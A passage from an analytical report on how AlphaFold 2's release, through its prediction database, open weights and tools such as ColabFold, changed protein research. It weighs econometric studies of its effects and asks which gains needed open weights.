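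The cost of use would also have to be similar. Many of the scientists who wanted Celera's data or the satellite images mainly lacked access, so removing the restriction was enough to get work started. Free weights will help a laboratory less if its main obstacle is processors or trained staff. The mouse study is the better guide here because researchers also had to feed and house the mice, though their universities often had the facilities already.

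DuPont relaxed its terms only for research. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* states that the company could still earn an appropriate return from commercial applications. The 30% increase therefore estimates the effect of replacing a restrictive academic licence with a generous one. It could apply to a developer that moves from case-by-case approval to a free non-commercial licence, but it doesn't show what drug companies would do with weights they could use commercially.

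The nearest precedent for hosted access to a model is Celera's website, where academics could see the data for free but could not redistribute them. Research still suffered, partly because scientists did not know what they had agreed to, so a hosted model with clear terms might hinder research less. It might also hinder research more, because its users can usually run only the calculations that its owner offers, while academics who had Celera's DVD could analyse the sequences however they liked.

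Finally, the resource has to last long enough for the research to accumulate. The gain from opening the mice nearly doubled, from 22% in the first few years to 43% in the later ones, and some of those strains had been in use since the late 1980s. A model that scientists abandon after a year would not reach either figure unless what they built with it stayed in use.

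## What AlphaFold 2 changed in research

Six studies published or updated since November 2025 examine how AlphaFold 2 changed research. Because everyone got the model and the database at once, these studies estimate the effect of AlphaFold 2 as a whole, not of its openness. Some compare proteins that gained a lot from its predictions with proteins that gained little, while others compare scientists who used it with scientists who didn't.

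### Proteins with and without a measured structure

Many of AlphaFold 2's predictions added little because the Protein Data Bank already held a measured structure of the protein, as it did for one of the chains of haemoglobin. The prediction for the protein that UniProt lists as Q9NPJ8 was new information, since nobody had measured its structure.

Hill and Stein compare unsolved proteins, which had no measured structure when AlphaFold 2's first predictions came out in July 2021, with solved ones, which already had one. The pandemic and changes in research funding presumably affected work on both groups, so if research shifted towards unsolved proteins after 2021, the predictions are a likely reason. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another.

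The researchers began with the 570,829 proteins in Swiss-Prot and removed those without a prediction in the AlphaFold Database. These were mainly viral proteins, which the database left out for safety reasons, and very short or very long ones. For each of the remaining 546,646 proteins and each year from 2017 to 2024, they counted the papers that Swiss-Prot's curators had linked to it. They excluded papers reporting a structure because they wanted to know whether predictions had helped other kinds of research.

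The two groups started from very different levels. Between 2017 and 2020 the average solved protein had 4.83 papers and the average unsolved one had 0.55. If research on both had then grown by 10%, solved proteins would have gained about 0.5 papers each and unsolved ones about 0.05. A comparison of the number of papers added would wrongly suggest that unsolved proteins were falling behind. Hill and Stein therefore compare growth rates, with this model of the expected number of papers on a protein in year *t*:

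expected papers = exp(α + λU + τₜ + κₜU)

Here U is 1 for an unsolved protein and 0 for a solved one, λ is the lasting gap between the two groups, and τₜ is the change since 2020 that both groups share. κₜ measures how much faster research on unsolved proteins grew. If κₜ is 0.2, unsolved proteins have e^0.2, or 1.22, times as many papers as they would have had if their research had grown at the same rate as research on solved ones. The method assumes that without AlphaFold, research on the two groups would have grown at the same rate, as it roughly did from 2017 to 2020.

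### More research on unsolved proteins

After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein count papers that concern several proteins. By 2024 the gap had reached 35% to 40%. Studies of what proteins do increased first. Papers on disease, on how proteins interact and on when cells produce them followed from about 2023, and by 2024 had risen by 60% to 100% relative to those on solved proteins. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly distant relative had a measured structure, the average effect fell to between 7% and 17%.

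All these figures are relative. The yearly number of papers in the data fell after 2021 for both groups, by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones on the simplest count, and the 16% is the relative difference between those declines. Much of the fall probably reflects a backlog, since curators take time to link new papers to proteins. A backlog that was equal for both groups would not affect the 16%. But curators leave out papers that repeat what is already known, and if they deal first with papers on little-known proteins when they are short of time, part of the 16% comes from their priorities.

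Before the release, scientists published about 21,000 papers a year on unsolved proteins, with each paper's count divided among the proteins it covers. A 22% rise would mean about 4,700 more of these papers a year, but the total number of papers would grow by that much only if none of them replaced a paper on a solved protein. Some probably did, as with the engineered mice. Hill and Stein describe the result as a shift in the direction of research, which is what their method can show.

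Hill and Stein used citations to check whether AlphaFold caused the shift. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely than papers on solved ones to cite one of the three main AlphaFold papers. This is consistent with AlphaFold causing the shift, but only about 2% of all the papers cited any of the three, which is too few to account for the 35% to 40% rise by themselves. Either many scientists looked up a prediction without citing it, which Hill and Stein think likely, or something else contributed.

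Another check uses the database's minimum length for proteins. Among proteins of 10 to 50 amino acids without solved structures, those with more than 15 generally received a prediction and shorter ones did not. Research on the longer proteins rose about 14-fold relative to the shorter ones, but the uncertainty range for 2024 is 2-fold to 200-fold. This result supports the claim that predictions led to more research, but it is too imprecise to estimate how much more.

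### Experiments continued

Laboratories kept measuring protein structures after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021, which suggests that its predictions are not as good as measurements. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and March 2024, and found no fall in deposits after the release. Near the end of that period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not only finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing measured structures at about the same rate.

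Structural biologists keep measuring proteins partly because predictions can be wrong or incomplete. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with measured ones and estimated that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold 2 also usually gives a protein's default shape, while a drug developer may need the protein's shape with a drug attached. Structural biologists may also keep measuring because they were trained to do it. Journals' continued interest in the measurements is evidence against this, though their reviewers may be structural biologists with the same training.

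AlphaFold 2's predictions changed how laboratories determine protein structures by X-ray crystallography, which involves working backwards from scattered X-rays to the structure. This is much easier when researchers can start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their sequence. Before AlphaFold 2, researchers used the technique for just under half of the proteins with no relative of known structure. Afterwards, that share rose by 21 percentage points. It rose by 12 points for proteins with only distant relatives and by 5 to 7 points for those with closer ones, where more than 90% of projects already used the technique.

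Many researchers also recorded which starting model they had used. By early 2024, more than half of those working on a protein without a sufficiently similar measured relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those who had such a relative. This is the study's most direct evidence that scientists used the predictions, because it doesn't depend on what they chose to cite. It also suggests that laboratories may have solved the same number of structures with less time and money, a benefit that a count of structures would miss. Nobody has estimated the size of any savings.

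### Scientists who cited AlphaFold 2

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, followed scientists rather than proteins. They did the study for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that was commissioned to carry it out, according to the group's *Impacts of AI in Science*. Google DeepMind supported the work, but the group kept control of the methods and conclusions.

The study treated a scientist's first citation of AlphaFold 2 as the date of adoption and compared the scientist's output before and after it. The comparison group was other structural biologists, matched to the adopters on location, field, and earlier publications and citations. Matching makes the groups similar on these measures, but it cannot account for differences in ambition or in promising projects that have not yet produced a paper.

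The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for scientists who had cited other recent advances, using three sets of highly cited papers: other AI methods, protein prediction without AI, and other new techniques in structural biology. If adopters of AlphaFold did better only because energetic scientists try new methods early, adopters of these other methods should have done better too.

| Outcome | Researchers who cited AlphaFold 2 | Laboratories | Those who cited other new methods |
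|---|---|---|---|
| Structures submitted | 45% more | 27% more | Mostly no clear increase |
| First structures of a protein | 49% more | 44% more | Mostly no clear increase |
| Publications | 2.5% more | 5.1% more, weak evidence | Similar, but no gain for laboratories using other AI |
| Citations received | 8.1% more | 10.4% more | Smaller gains, but the difference could be chance |
| Citations in clinical articles | No clear change | No clear change | A gain only for prediction without AI |
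| Citations in patents | 23% more | 34% more | Similar for most researchers, weaker for laboratories |

The increase in structures stands out because users of other new methods saw no comparable increase. The gains in publications are small, and the comparison is least reliable here because adopters' publication counts were already following a somewhat different trend before they cited AlphaFold.

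Measures of AlphaFold 2's effect on medicine give mixed results. A paper that built on AlphaFold 2, directly or through other papers, was about twice as likely as a typical structural biology paper to be cited in a clinical article. Yet the scientists and laboratories that adopted it received no more clinical citations than before. Adopters were 9% more likely to produce disease-related research, but one summary in the same report says that adoption had no link to disease research. Patents cited adopters' work more often, though for individual researchers the gain was about the same as for other AI methods. A patent citation shows only that someone thought the work relevant to an invention, which may never become a product.

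Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot claim to have isolated a causal effect. Their comparison with other methods accounts for scientists who tend to adopt new methods early, but not for those who adopt AlphaFold because they are about to solve a structure. For example, a biologist who has grown crystals of a difficult protein might use an AlphaFold prediction as a starting model and cite AlphaFold in the paper that reports the structure. That paper makes her an adopter and also adds a structure to her total. Some of the 45% could therefore come from structures that would have been solved without AlphaFold. This problem would affect scientists citing a new microscopy method less, because they might cite it for many other reasons.

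### More structures from adopters, but not from the field

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson find that adopters submitted 45% more structures, while Hill and Stein find that the total hardly changed. The simplest explanation for the difference is that adopters are a minority. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank and found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cite AlphaFold 2.

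Suppose AlphaFold raised these scientists' output by 45%. They contributed about 20 of every 100 structures deposited in 2024, and without AlphaFold they would have contributed 14. The field would then have produced 94 structures instead of 100, so AlphaFold would have raised the total by about 7%. Hill and Stein's sample averages about 2,100 structures a quarter, and quarter-to-quarter variation could easily hide a rise of that size, though they do describe the rate after the release as perhaps slightly higher.

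Adopters' true share of structures may be larger, because the Innovation Growth Lab study counts scientists as adopters permanently once they have cited AlphaFold. If adopters produced 40% of all structures, the total should have risen by 14%, which would be easier to detect. A share that large would make it more likely that the 45% overstates AlphaFold's effect, or that adopters took projects and time on shared X-ray equipment from other laboratories. Hill and Stein's evidence on the total can't settle this either, because they compare deposits before and after July 2021, and the number might have fallen without AlphaFold.

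By the calculation above, AlphaFold accounted for six of every 100 structures in 2024, assuming the whole difference is causal. Applying the 45% to the whole field would overstate that figure as 31.

Summaries for a wider audience leave out most of these qualifications. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes AlphaFold as "helping researchers determine more structures", although the full study reports only an association. The short version of the study (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025) describes the effects as typically equal to or greater than those of other new methods. That is true of structures, but the advantage in citations could be due to chance, and the clinical results for scientists show no advantage. The summary in the full study also credits AlphaFold's "open resources", but the study did not test their effect.

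Summaries of Hill and Stein's study have also changed its findings. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports more research on "previously unstudied proteins", but the study sorted proteins by whether anyone had measured their structure. More than 50,000 of the proteins without a measured structure already had papers about them between 2017 and 2020. Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* says that AI tools let scientists make discoveries faster, but Hill and Stein did not measure how long discoveries took.

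### New proteins or familiar ones

Sun and colleagues found that the share of novel structures among those deposited in the Protein Data Bank had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. They sorted the entries into families whose members share at least 70% of their sequence, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from its family before, allowing a year's grace for projects already under way. They believe AlphaFold 2 made unfamiliar proteins less daunting to study, although a model trained on existing structures could also draw scientists towards proteins much like those they already know.

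By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if its decline had continued. That figure assumes the decline would have stayed linear for more than three years, but evidence besides the timing also suggests a link to AlphaFold. The change appeared among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence and was largely absent among those it predicts poorly. Papers citing AlphaFold also dealt with 38% more novel proteins than other papers of the same period.

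Sun and colleagues found that the structures in those papers were of lower quality on average. The difference disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the original X-ray data, so the likely reason is that scientists were using AlphaFold on harder proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson similarly found that adopters had about 50% higher odds of depositing a structure with a new overall shape, and that adopters' structures tended to have lower resolution.

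Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive. For 530,495 proteins, they measured how much of each one AlphaFold predicts confidently. Confident prediction of the whole protein raised deposits of experimental structures by 41%. But the increase came from proteins that laboratories had already measured, where further deposits rose by 64%. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that laboratories did solve for the first time tended to be more closely related to proteins with known structures. Many of the additional experiments examined how a protein changes shape or binds to a drug, which AlphaFold 2 usually can't show.

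Part of this disagreement comes from definitions. Sun and colleagues count a protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a measured one as novel, but Mohnen and Gans would place it close to existing knowledge. The studies also have different baselines. Sun and colleagues found that a decline had stopped, which is compatible with Mohnen and Gans finding no increase. But the findings still conflict on structures with new overall shapes. Mohnen and Gans found that these became less common, while adopters in the Innovation Growth Lab study produced more of them. Adopters could have moved towards unfamiliar proteins while the rest of the field moved away from them, but nobody has tested this.

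According to Hill and Stein, Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) found that structural biologists turned away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well, particularly those with little demand from other scientists. Hill and Stein themselves saw almost no such shift across the whole field, where the average confidence score of the proteins laboratories measured fell by only one point out of 100. Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, which could reveal a shift that does not show in the overall average. It would also make sense for laboratories to skip the first measurement of a well-predicted protein but do more experiments on one that many people want to understand.

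The proteins these experiments study affect later models, because developers train those models on the Protein Data Bank. If Mohnen and Gans are right, the archive is gaining detail on familiar proteins and receiving fewer examples from unexplored families. A laboratory has little reason to consider this when it chooses a project. A full account of the return on a released model would include its effect, good or bad, on the data available for the next one.

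The evidence is more consistent for research beyond structural biology. Sun and colleagues also used text-mining software to find the genes in biomedical papers and a language model to classify papers by whether they used structural information. Among 248,191 papers that did, the share studying genes without a measured structure was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend in 2025. The share studying human genes that scientists had tended to neglect also rose.

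This result agrees with Hill and Stein's without relying on Swiss-Prot's curators, but it has a different weakness. Before AlphaFold, a paper about a gene with no measured structure usually had no structure to use, so it fell outside the group. A similar paper written later by the same biologist would fall inside the group if it used a predicted structure. The share would therefore rise even if nobody had changed which gene they studied. Hill and Stein avoid this problem by counting papers whether or not they use a structure. Together, the two studies make a real shift towards unsolved proteins likely, though its size is uncertain.

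### Who gained

*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields and found that AlphaFold 2, though free, helped established scientists more than less established ones. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations and they published 4% more in high-impact journals. The gap between highly cited and less cited researchers widened. Highly cited researchers were twice as likely to use AlphaFold 2 successfully in their work, and the leading authors on protein-structure papers became more experienced on average.

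This finding needs some caution because Yu's earlier version suggested the opposite. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson summarise the 2024 draft as showing that AlphaFold 2 narrowed the citation gap. They also found no extra benefit for scientists with a long record of depositing structures. However, laboratory experience is different from a high citation count, and a much-cited scientist may gain from a larger team or better-known collaborators.

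If the newer result holds, free access was not enough to equalise the benefits. A prediction is more useful to a laboratory that can test the ideas it suggests. The satellite and mouse studies found that cheaper or easier access brought in new users. AlphaFold may have done so too, since Yu's comparison covers only people already in the field and so does not rule this out.

### What five years can show about medicines

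Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing its structure can help chemists find a molecule that fits. Hill and Stein looked for an effect in ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory tests that measure whether a possible drug acts on a given protein. They repeated their comparison of solved and unsolved proteins up to 2024 and found no detectable shift towards the unsolved ones.

That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The central estimate is a 2% rise relative to solved proteins, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the data can't rule out an increase as large as the average increase in basic research. The range is wide because scientists test drugs on very few proteins, and only about 1% of those in the sample had any such test on record. Drug companies also keep many of their results private, so a company's work on a newly predicted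 protein, begun in 2022, might not appear in ChEMBL.

Hill and Stein consider two reasons why drug research may not have followed basic research. They find it more plausible that a structure alone is not enough. Before a company pays for chemistry, it wants evidence that a protein contributes to a disease, and that takes experiments on cells and animals. The recent increase in disease papers on unsolved proteins suggests that this work has begun. If this explanation is right, drug tests on those proteins should increase in the next few years. The other possible reason is that scientists had already measured the structures of the most useful drug targets, leaving AlphaFold to fill in proteins of little medical interest. Hill and Stein doubt this, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of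 them.

Approved medicines will take longer. Saquinavir, an HIV drug designed around the structure of a viral protein, reached patients in 1995, six years after scientists first reported that structure. Regulators had sped up their reviews because of the AIDS epidemic, and the process more typically takes 10 to 15 years. A project that started from a prediction in July 2021 would produce a medicine in 2027 at saquinavir's pace, and between 2031 and 2036 at the usual one. The absence of such a medicine by December 2026 therefore doesn't suggest that AlphaFold has failed to help, but the clinical and patent citations aren't evidence that one is coming.

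Even a later count of new drugs would need a suitable comparison. Hill and Stein's method detects only differences between solved and unsolved proteins. If AlphaFold helped chemists equally with both, for instance by predicting the effect of changing part of a well-known protein, the method would show no effect even if drug research sped up considerably.

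## Whether the gains came from AlphaFold's database or from its weights

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights and its database of predictions together, but it could have released the database alone. According to BioRN, a German life-science network, biologists spent months after AlphaFold 2's success at CASP wondering whether the company would open the code. If the research gains came mostly from people looking up stored structures, those gains are evidence for publishing predictions rather than weights.

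The main studies of AlphaFold 2 can't separate the gains from its database from the gains from its weights. Hill and Stein don't distinguish people who downloaded a structure from people who computed one. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson track citations to three papers, which describe AlphaFold 2, the database, and AlphaFold-Multimer, a version that predicts protein complexes. Nearly 41,000 papers cite at least one of the three, about 68% of them as part of their methods. But a biologist who downloads a stored structure and one who runs the model on her own sequence would both cite AlphaFold as a method.

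### What each release adds to the other

Frontier Economics' case study of the database compared the actual world with one in which only the model existed. That is the right comparison for a funder deciding whether to pay for a database of predictions. Making the case for open weights requires comparing the actual world with one in which only the database existed.

These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose biologists have 100 questions that a stored structure would answer and 20 that require running the model. Anyone can use the database, but only 40 of the first 100 questions come from people who could run the model. Biologists could answer 60 questions with the weights alone (those 40 plus the other 20), 100 with the database alone, and 120 with both. The database therefore adds 60 answers to the weights, while the weights add only 20 to the database. If easier software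 let people run the model for 80 of the first 100 questions, the database would also add only 20.

### Measuring the difference in topics

EMBL-EBI searched papers published between January 2018 and July 2025 for mentions of the Protein Data Bank or the AlphaFold Database. Frontier Economics looked up the results in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that assigns topics to papers. It added papers that cite the original AlphaFold 2 paper or the ColabFold paper, which it groups together as "the algorithm". It then compared papers that mention only the database with papers that cite only the algorithm.

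To measure how far apart two groups' topics are, they used the Hellinger distance:

distance = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ is the share of the first group's papers on topic *i*, and qᵢ is the same share for the second group. The distance is 0 if both groups have the same mix of topics and 1 if they have no topic in common. Suppose there are only two topics, enzymes and cancer. If the first group's papers split evenly between them and the second group's split 90 to 10, the distance is 0.32. If the second group's split 96 to 4, it is 0.41.

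The distance between the database papers and the algorithm papers was also 0.41, which is greater than the 0.33 between Protein Data Bank papers from before and after the AlphaFold Database's release. This comparison is needed because even two random samples of the same research would be some distance apart when many topics have only a few papers each. Frontier Economics also drew samples of equal size, since 148,692 papers mentioned the Protein Data Bank and only 4,925 mentioned the AlphaFold Database.

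They measured variety within each group by the effective number of topics:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four topics each have a quarter of the papers, the effective number of topics is 4. If one topic has 70% of the papers and the other three have 10% each, the effective number falls to 2.6. The database papers were more varied than the algorithm papers, at 327 versus 258. Papers that mention the Protein Data Bank were more varied still, at 352.

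Frontier Economics expected the database papers to appear in a wider range of journals too, but they did not. The effective number of places of publication was 261 for the database and 259 for the algorithm. Many papers in both groups were still preprints, so a difference may still emerge when journals publish them.

### More papers, or more ways to be counted

The number of papers that mention or cite any of the three resources rose by 24% after the database's release, or by 37% if papers on COVID-19 are left out. By the second quarter of 2025, one in four of the non-COVID papers mentioned the AlphaFold Database. Mentions of the Protein Data Bank had fallen by only 1%, so the new database does not seem to have replaced the old one. The number of papers that cite only the algorithm appeared to be declining, perhaps because scientists had moved to the database, AlphaFold 3 or AlphaFold-Multimer.

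Frontier Economics say the database clearly supports "net new research", but they also say that their method does not allow causal statements. The second statement is sounder, because the count could have risen even if nobody had published an extra paper. Before July 2021, neither the AlphaFold Database nor the AlphaFold 2 paper existed, so a paper was counted only if it mentioned the Protein Data Bank. A botanist's paper on a plant enzyme that would previously have been published without any structure is now counted if it mentions a predicted one.

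### Who cites what

A citation of the algorithm doesn't show that anyone ran it, which is a further problem for the comparison of topics. In an early version of the database's terms, *License and Disclaimer*, EMBL-EBI asked database users to cite the AlphaFold 2 paper and named no paper about the database. In *How to cite AlphaFold*, EMBL-EBI asks everyone who uses AlphaFold 2 in any way to cite the AlphaFold 2 paper, and database users to cite papers about the database as well. Frontier Economics identified database papers by searching their text, and algorithm papers by their citations. The table shows how this method would classify different papers.

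| What the scientist did | What the paper contains | Group in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up a structure, named the database and cited AlphaFold 2 as requested | Mention and citation | Neither, because it belongs to both |
| Looked up a structure but called it only "an AlphaFold model" | Citation | Algorithm |
| Ran the model on a new sequence | Citation | Algorithm |
| Built a rival model and cited AlphaFold 2 as earlier work | Citation | Algorithm |
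| Looked up a structure and named the database without citing AlphaFold 2 | Mention | Database |

Database users in the algorithm group make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true difference between looking up structures and running the model could be larger than 0.41. Papers about rival models have the opposite effect, because they differ in topic from database users' papers for reasons other than running AlphaFold 2. If many of them concern machine learning, they also reduce the variety of the algorithm group. Nobody knows which error is larger. Reading each paper's methods section, or having a language model do it, would sort the papers more accurately.

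Another complication for future studies is that EMBL-EBI, in *Citing the database*, asks people who look up one of the protein complexes added in 2026 to cite the ColabFold paper too. Researchers computed those complexes with ColabFold's methods.

### A second comparison from citations

Most scientists seem to follow the citation request. In their peer-reviewed study *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego (2025) found 3,310 papers up to August 2024 that cited the database's first paper. Of these, 2,651 (80%) also cited the AlphaFold 2 paper. The study compares the other 659 with 13,049 papers that cited only the AlphaFold 2 paper, so its database group leaves out four fifths of the papers that cite the database.

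Romasanta and colleagues used software to sort the papers' titles, abstracts and keywords into ten topics. Database papers leaned towards drug discovery, the mechanisms of disease, and large molecular complexes. Algorithm papers leaned towards machine learning and protein prediction, as one would expect if many of them cite AlphaFold 2 as computer science. They take this difference as a sign that the database carries AlphaFold's results into practical research. That is plausible, but a paper's topic is a poor guide to how its authors used AlphaFold. Database papers leaned towards complexes even though the database held only single proteins at the time, and anyone who wanted a predicted complex had to run a model.

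Romasanta and colleagues also paired each of the 659 database papers with an algorithm paper from the same year and the same journal or field. The database papers averaged 4.9 organisations and the algorithm papers 5.6. The researchers tentatively suggest that ready-made structures reduce the need for partners with computing power. However, papers that cite both the database and the algorithm also averaged 5.6, and they should include most papers by scientists who used the database and cited it as requested. If the database made large collaborations less necessary, these papers should also have a lower average, although they were not matched in the same way.

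The evidence that the database reached less prominent institutions is also weak. Masaryk University in Brno published the most database-only papers, with 45, but the French research agency CNRS and Harvard came next with 44 and 41. Database papers received more citations on average (7.0 versus 4.5), but the difference could be due to chance, and the median paper in each group had one citation.

Both studies suggest that database users work on somewhat different subjects than people who cite the model do. Neither can show what those users would have done without the database, or how much research depended on the weights.

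### What ColabFold made possible

Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI tell people to run the open code themselves if the database doesn't meet their needs. At first this was hard, partly because AlphaFold 2's search for related sequences could take hours for a single protein.

*ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) made this step much easier by replacing AlphaFold 2's search with one that is 40 to 60 times faster and runs on a shared server. The software then gives the sequences it finds to AlphaFold 2's released weights. A typical prediction takes a fifth of the time, and the average accuracy on the CASP proteins was practically the same (0.887 against 0.888, where 1 is a perfect match). The software can predict nearly 1,000 structures a day when run in batches on a server with one graphics processor.

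Small laboratories and classrooms can therefore run the model. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, a guide for biochemistry teachers, recommends ColabFold to colleges without a computer cluster and reports that most test predictions took between 30 minutes and an hour. In *Molecular Dynamics and In Vitro Studies Elucidating the Tunable Features*, a laboratory developing a way to deliver the compound curcumin pasted five variants of a protein into ColabFold's website, one at a time. Predictions for variants need careful interpretation because AlphaFold 2 may give a normal-looking structure for a protein that a mutation would cause to unfold.

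The database also cannot include newly invented proteins. Designers can run a new protein's sequence through AlphaFold 2 to see whether the predicted shape matches the one they intended. An invented protein has no relatives in nature, so the model lacks the evolutionary patterns it normally uses, but *Predicted models and CCP4*, a guide for structural biologists, says the results are sometimes still useful. Mirdita and colleagues found that extra passes through the model can improve difficult predictions.

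A hosted version of AlphaFold 2 could have met many of these needs. The teacher, the curcumin laboratory and the protein designer each want to submit a sequence and receive a structure. They need the weights only if their sequences are confidential or the job is too large for a shared service. ColabFold's developers, for example, ration requests to their server and warn that some users may not be allowed to send sequences to a third party. Because the software and weights are open, users with confidential sequences or large jobs can run everything on their own machines.

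### Tools that needed the weights

ColabFold's developers needed more than a hosted service, because they replaced one stage of AlphaFold 2 and changed the settings of another. They also helped to discover that the model, which DeepMind first released to predict one protein at a time, could predict complexes. Mirdita and colleagues found that this often worked if they joined two proteins' sequences with a short artificial link. Another researcher, Baek, then showed that changing the position numbers inside the model worked as well, without a link. Only later did DeepMind release AlphaFold-Multimer, which it had trained for complexes.

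Users of a hosted service could have discovered the first trick, since the link is part of the sequence they submit. The second required access to the program's internal settings, which a hosted service would probably hide. Both were useful well before the database included complexes. Structural biologists used complexes predicted with ColabFold to help work out the structure of the human nuclear pore, the very large gateway for molecules entering and leaving a cell's nucleus.

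Other groups have worked around AlphaFold 2's tendency to predict only one shape for a protein that has several. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* describes a tool that gives the model small random samples of related sequences, which can produce different shapes. Its developers ran it on 2,126 *E. coli* proteins. *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* instead sorts the related sequences into subsets and generates 40 structures from each chosen subset. A hosted service could support either method only if its owner let users supply their own related sequences and run the model thousands of times.

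Developers of competing prediction systems also used the weights. *Petascale Homology Search for Structure Prediction* reports that the best automatic servers in the 2022 round of CASP were based on AlphaFold 2. These cases show that people outside DeepMind improved the model and found new uses for it. But no one has compared the number or quality of papers with and without these tools, so we don't know how much research would have been lost if DeepMind had kept the weights private.

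### Databases that outsiders computed

Open weights also let other people build databases. DeepMind left viruses out of the AlphaFold Database, so other groups ran prediction models on viral proteins. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* lists three of the resulting collections, with more than 351,000, 85,000 and 67,000 structures. It also lists collections of predicted protein pairs, including one with more than 106,000 pairs from fruit flies. The AlphaFold Database now includes the two larger viral collections and an outside laboratory's improved predictions for the parasites *Trypanosoma* and *Leishmania*.

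Outsiders can also repair a database its owners have neglected. Tsitsa and colleagues note that when the AlphaFold Database fell years behind UniProt, a project called AlphaSync began to recompute outdated entries. Without a model to run, its developers could only have reported the errors.

The newest parts of the AlphaFold Database came from the same released tools. Researchers predicted about 31 million complexes by running AlphaFold-Multimer through ColabFold or OpenFold, according to Han, Tsenkov and Venanzi's *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports that the partners had added 1.7 million high-confidence complexes by March 2026. Recomputing the hosted data would take about 17 million hours of GPU time, according to Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*.

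Open weights were not strictly necessary for every such project. For *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes* (Han, Narain and colleagues), Google DeepMind staff worked with outside scientists to predict structures from 2,812 sets of viral proteins. The company could have done this with private weights, but it is much less likely that it would have run every job the independent groups chose for themselves.

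### Comparisons that could separate the two

Viral proteins offer a way to test the effect of the weights without the database. From July 2021 until the outside collections appeared, scientists who wanted a predicted structure of a viral protein generally had to run a model. Economists could check whether research grew faster on viral proteins without a measured structure than on those with one. Hill and Stein removed proteins without a stored prediction, so their results don't measure this effect. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, because scientists were already turning to particular viruses for other reasons.

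The growth of the database allows the opposite test, because some proteins became easy to look up a year before others, though anyone with the weights and enough computing power could have predicted either group from the start. Williams used a similar one-year gap to study Celera's genes. The proteins would be harder to compare than the genes were, since DeepMind began with those of humans and other well-studied species.

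Hill and Stein's check on very short proteins is imprecise, but it comes close to isolating the database's effect, because the database leaves out proteins below a minimum length, while scientists could in principle run the model on proteins above or below it.

### Which gains support which kind of release

Some work is practical only with a very large database. An example is the Encyclopedia of Domains, which divides predicted structures into domains, the compact units that make up many proteins. Bertoni and colleagues report that it has supplied over 361 million domain annotations for more than 165 million proteins. At ColabFold's speed of 1,000 structures a day, one server would need about 450 years to predict that many proteins, so open weights would have been little help to a group that could not afford hundreds of servers.

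The table sorts the uses of AlphaFold 2 by the least open form of release that would have allowed them.

| Use | Least open release that would allow it |
|---|---|
| Looking up a natural protein that is in the database | Published predictions |
| Finding patterns across 165 million structures | Published predictions |
| Predicting a mutated or newly designed protein | Hosted access, unless the sequence is confidential |
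| Predicting a complex by linking two sequences | Hosted access |
| Computing a large collection that the owner has not chosen to produce | Open weights, or a host willing to run it |
| Replacing parts of the model or changing its internal settings | Open weights and code |

By this standard, Hill and Stein's main result is evidence for open data. Every protein in their sample had a prediction in the database, so the shift towards unsolved proteins could have happened even if DeepMind had published only the structures. Some of those scientists may have run ColabFold, but most would not have needed to. The same is true of crystallographers who start from a predicted structure of a natural protein. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's 45% increase in structures is harder to classify, because their adopters include both people who predicted complexes and people who downloaded structures of single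 proteins.

The gains that depended on open weights are real, but the evidence for them consists of tools, collections and individual discoveries. No study has measured how much they contributed to research. A developer who cites AlphaFold 2's measured effects to justify releasing weights would first have to show that publishing the predictions, and offering a hosted model for everything else, would have achieved much less.

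## How scientists use, adapt and replace released models

Several groups have counted how often scientists run, fine-tune and abandon released models of all kinds. These counts matter for any comparison with data archives, because the return on a model's weights depends on how many people adopt it, what they make from it and how soon they replace it.

### Citing, running and changing a model

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which are large trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the main results cover papers published from 2016 to 2024. The researchers had a language model read the three sentences around each citation and classify whether the citing scientists mentioned the cited model only as background, used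 it without changing its weights, or customised it by training it further. They counted both use and customisation as adoption.

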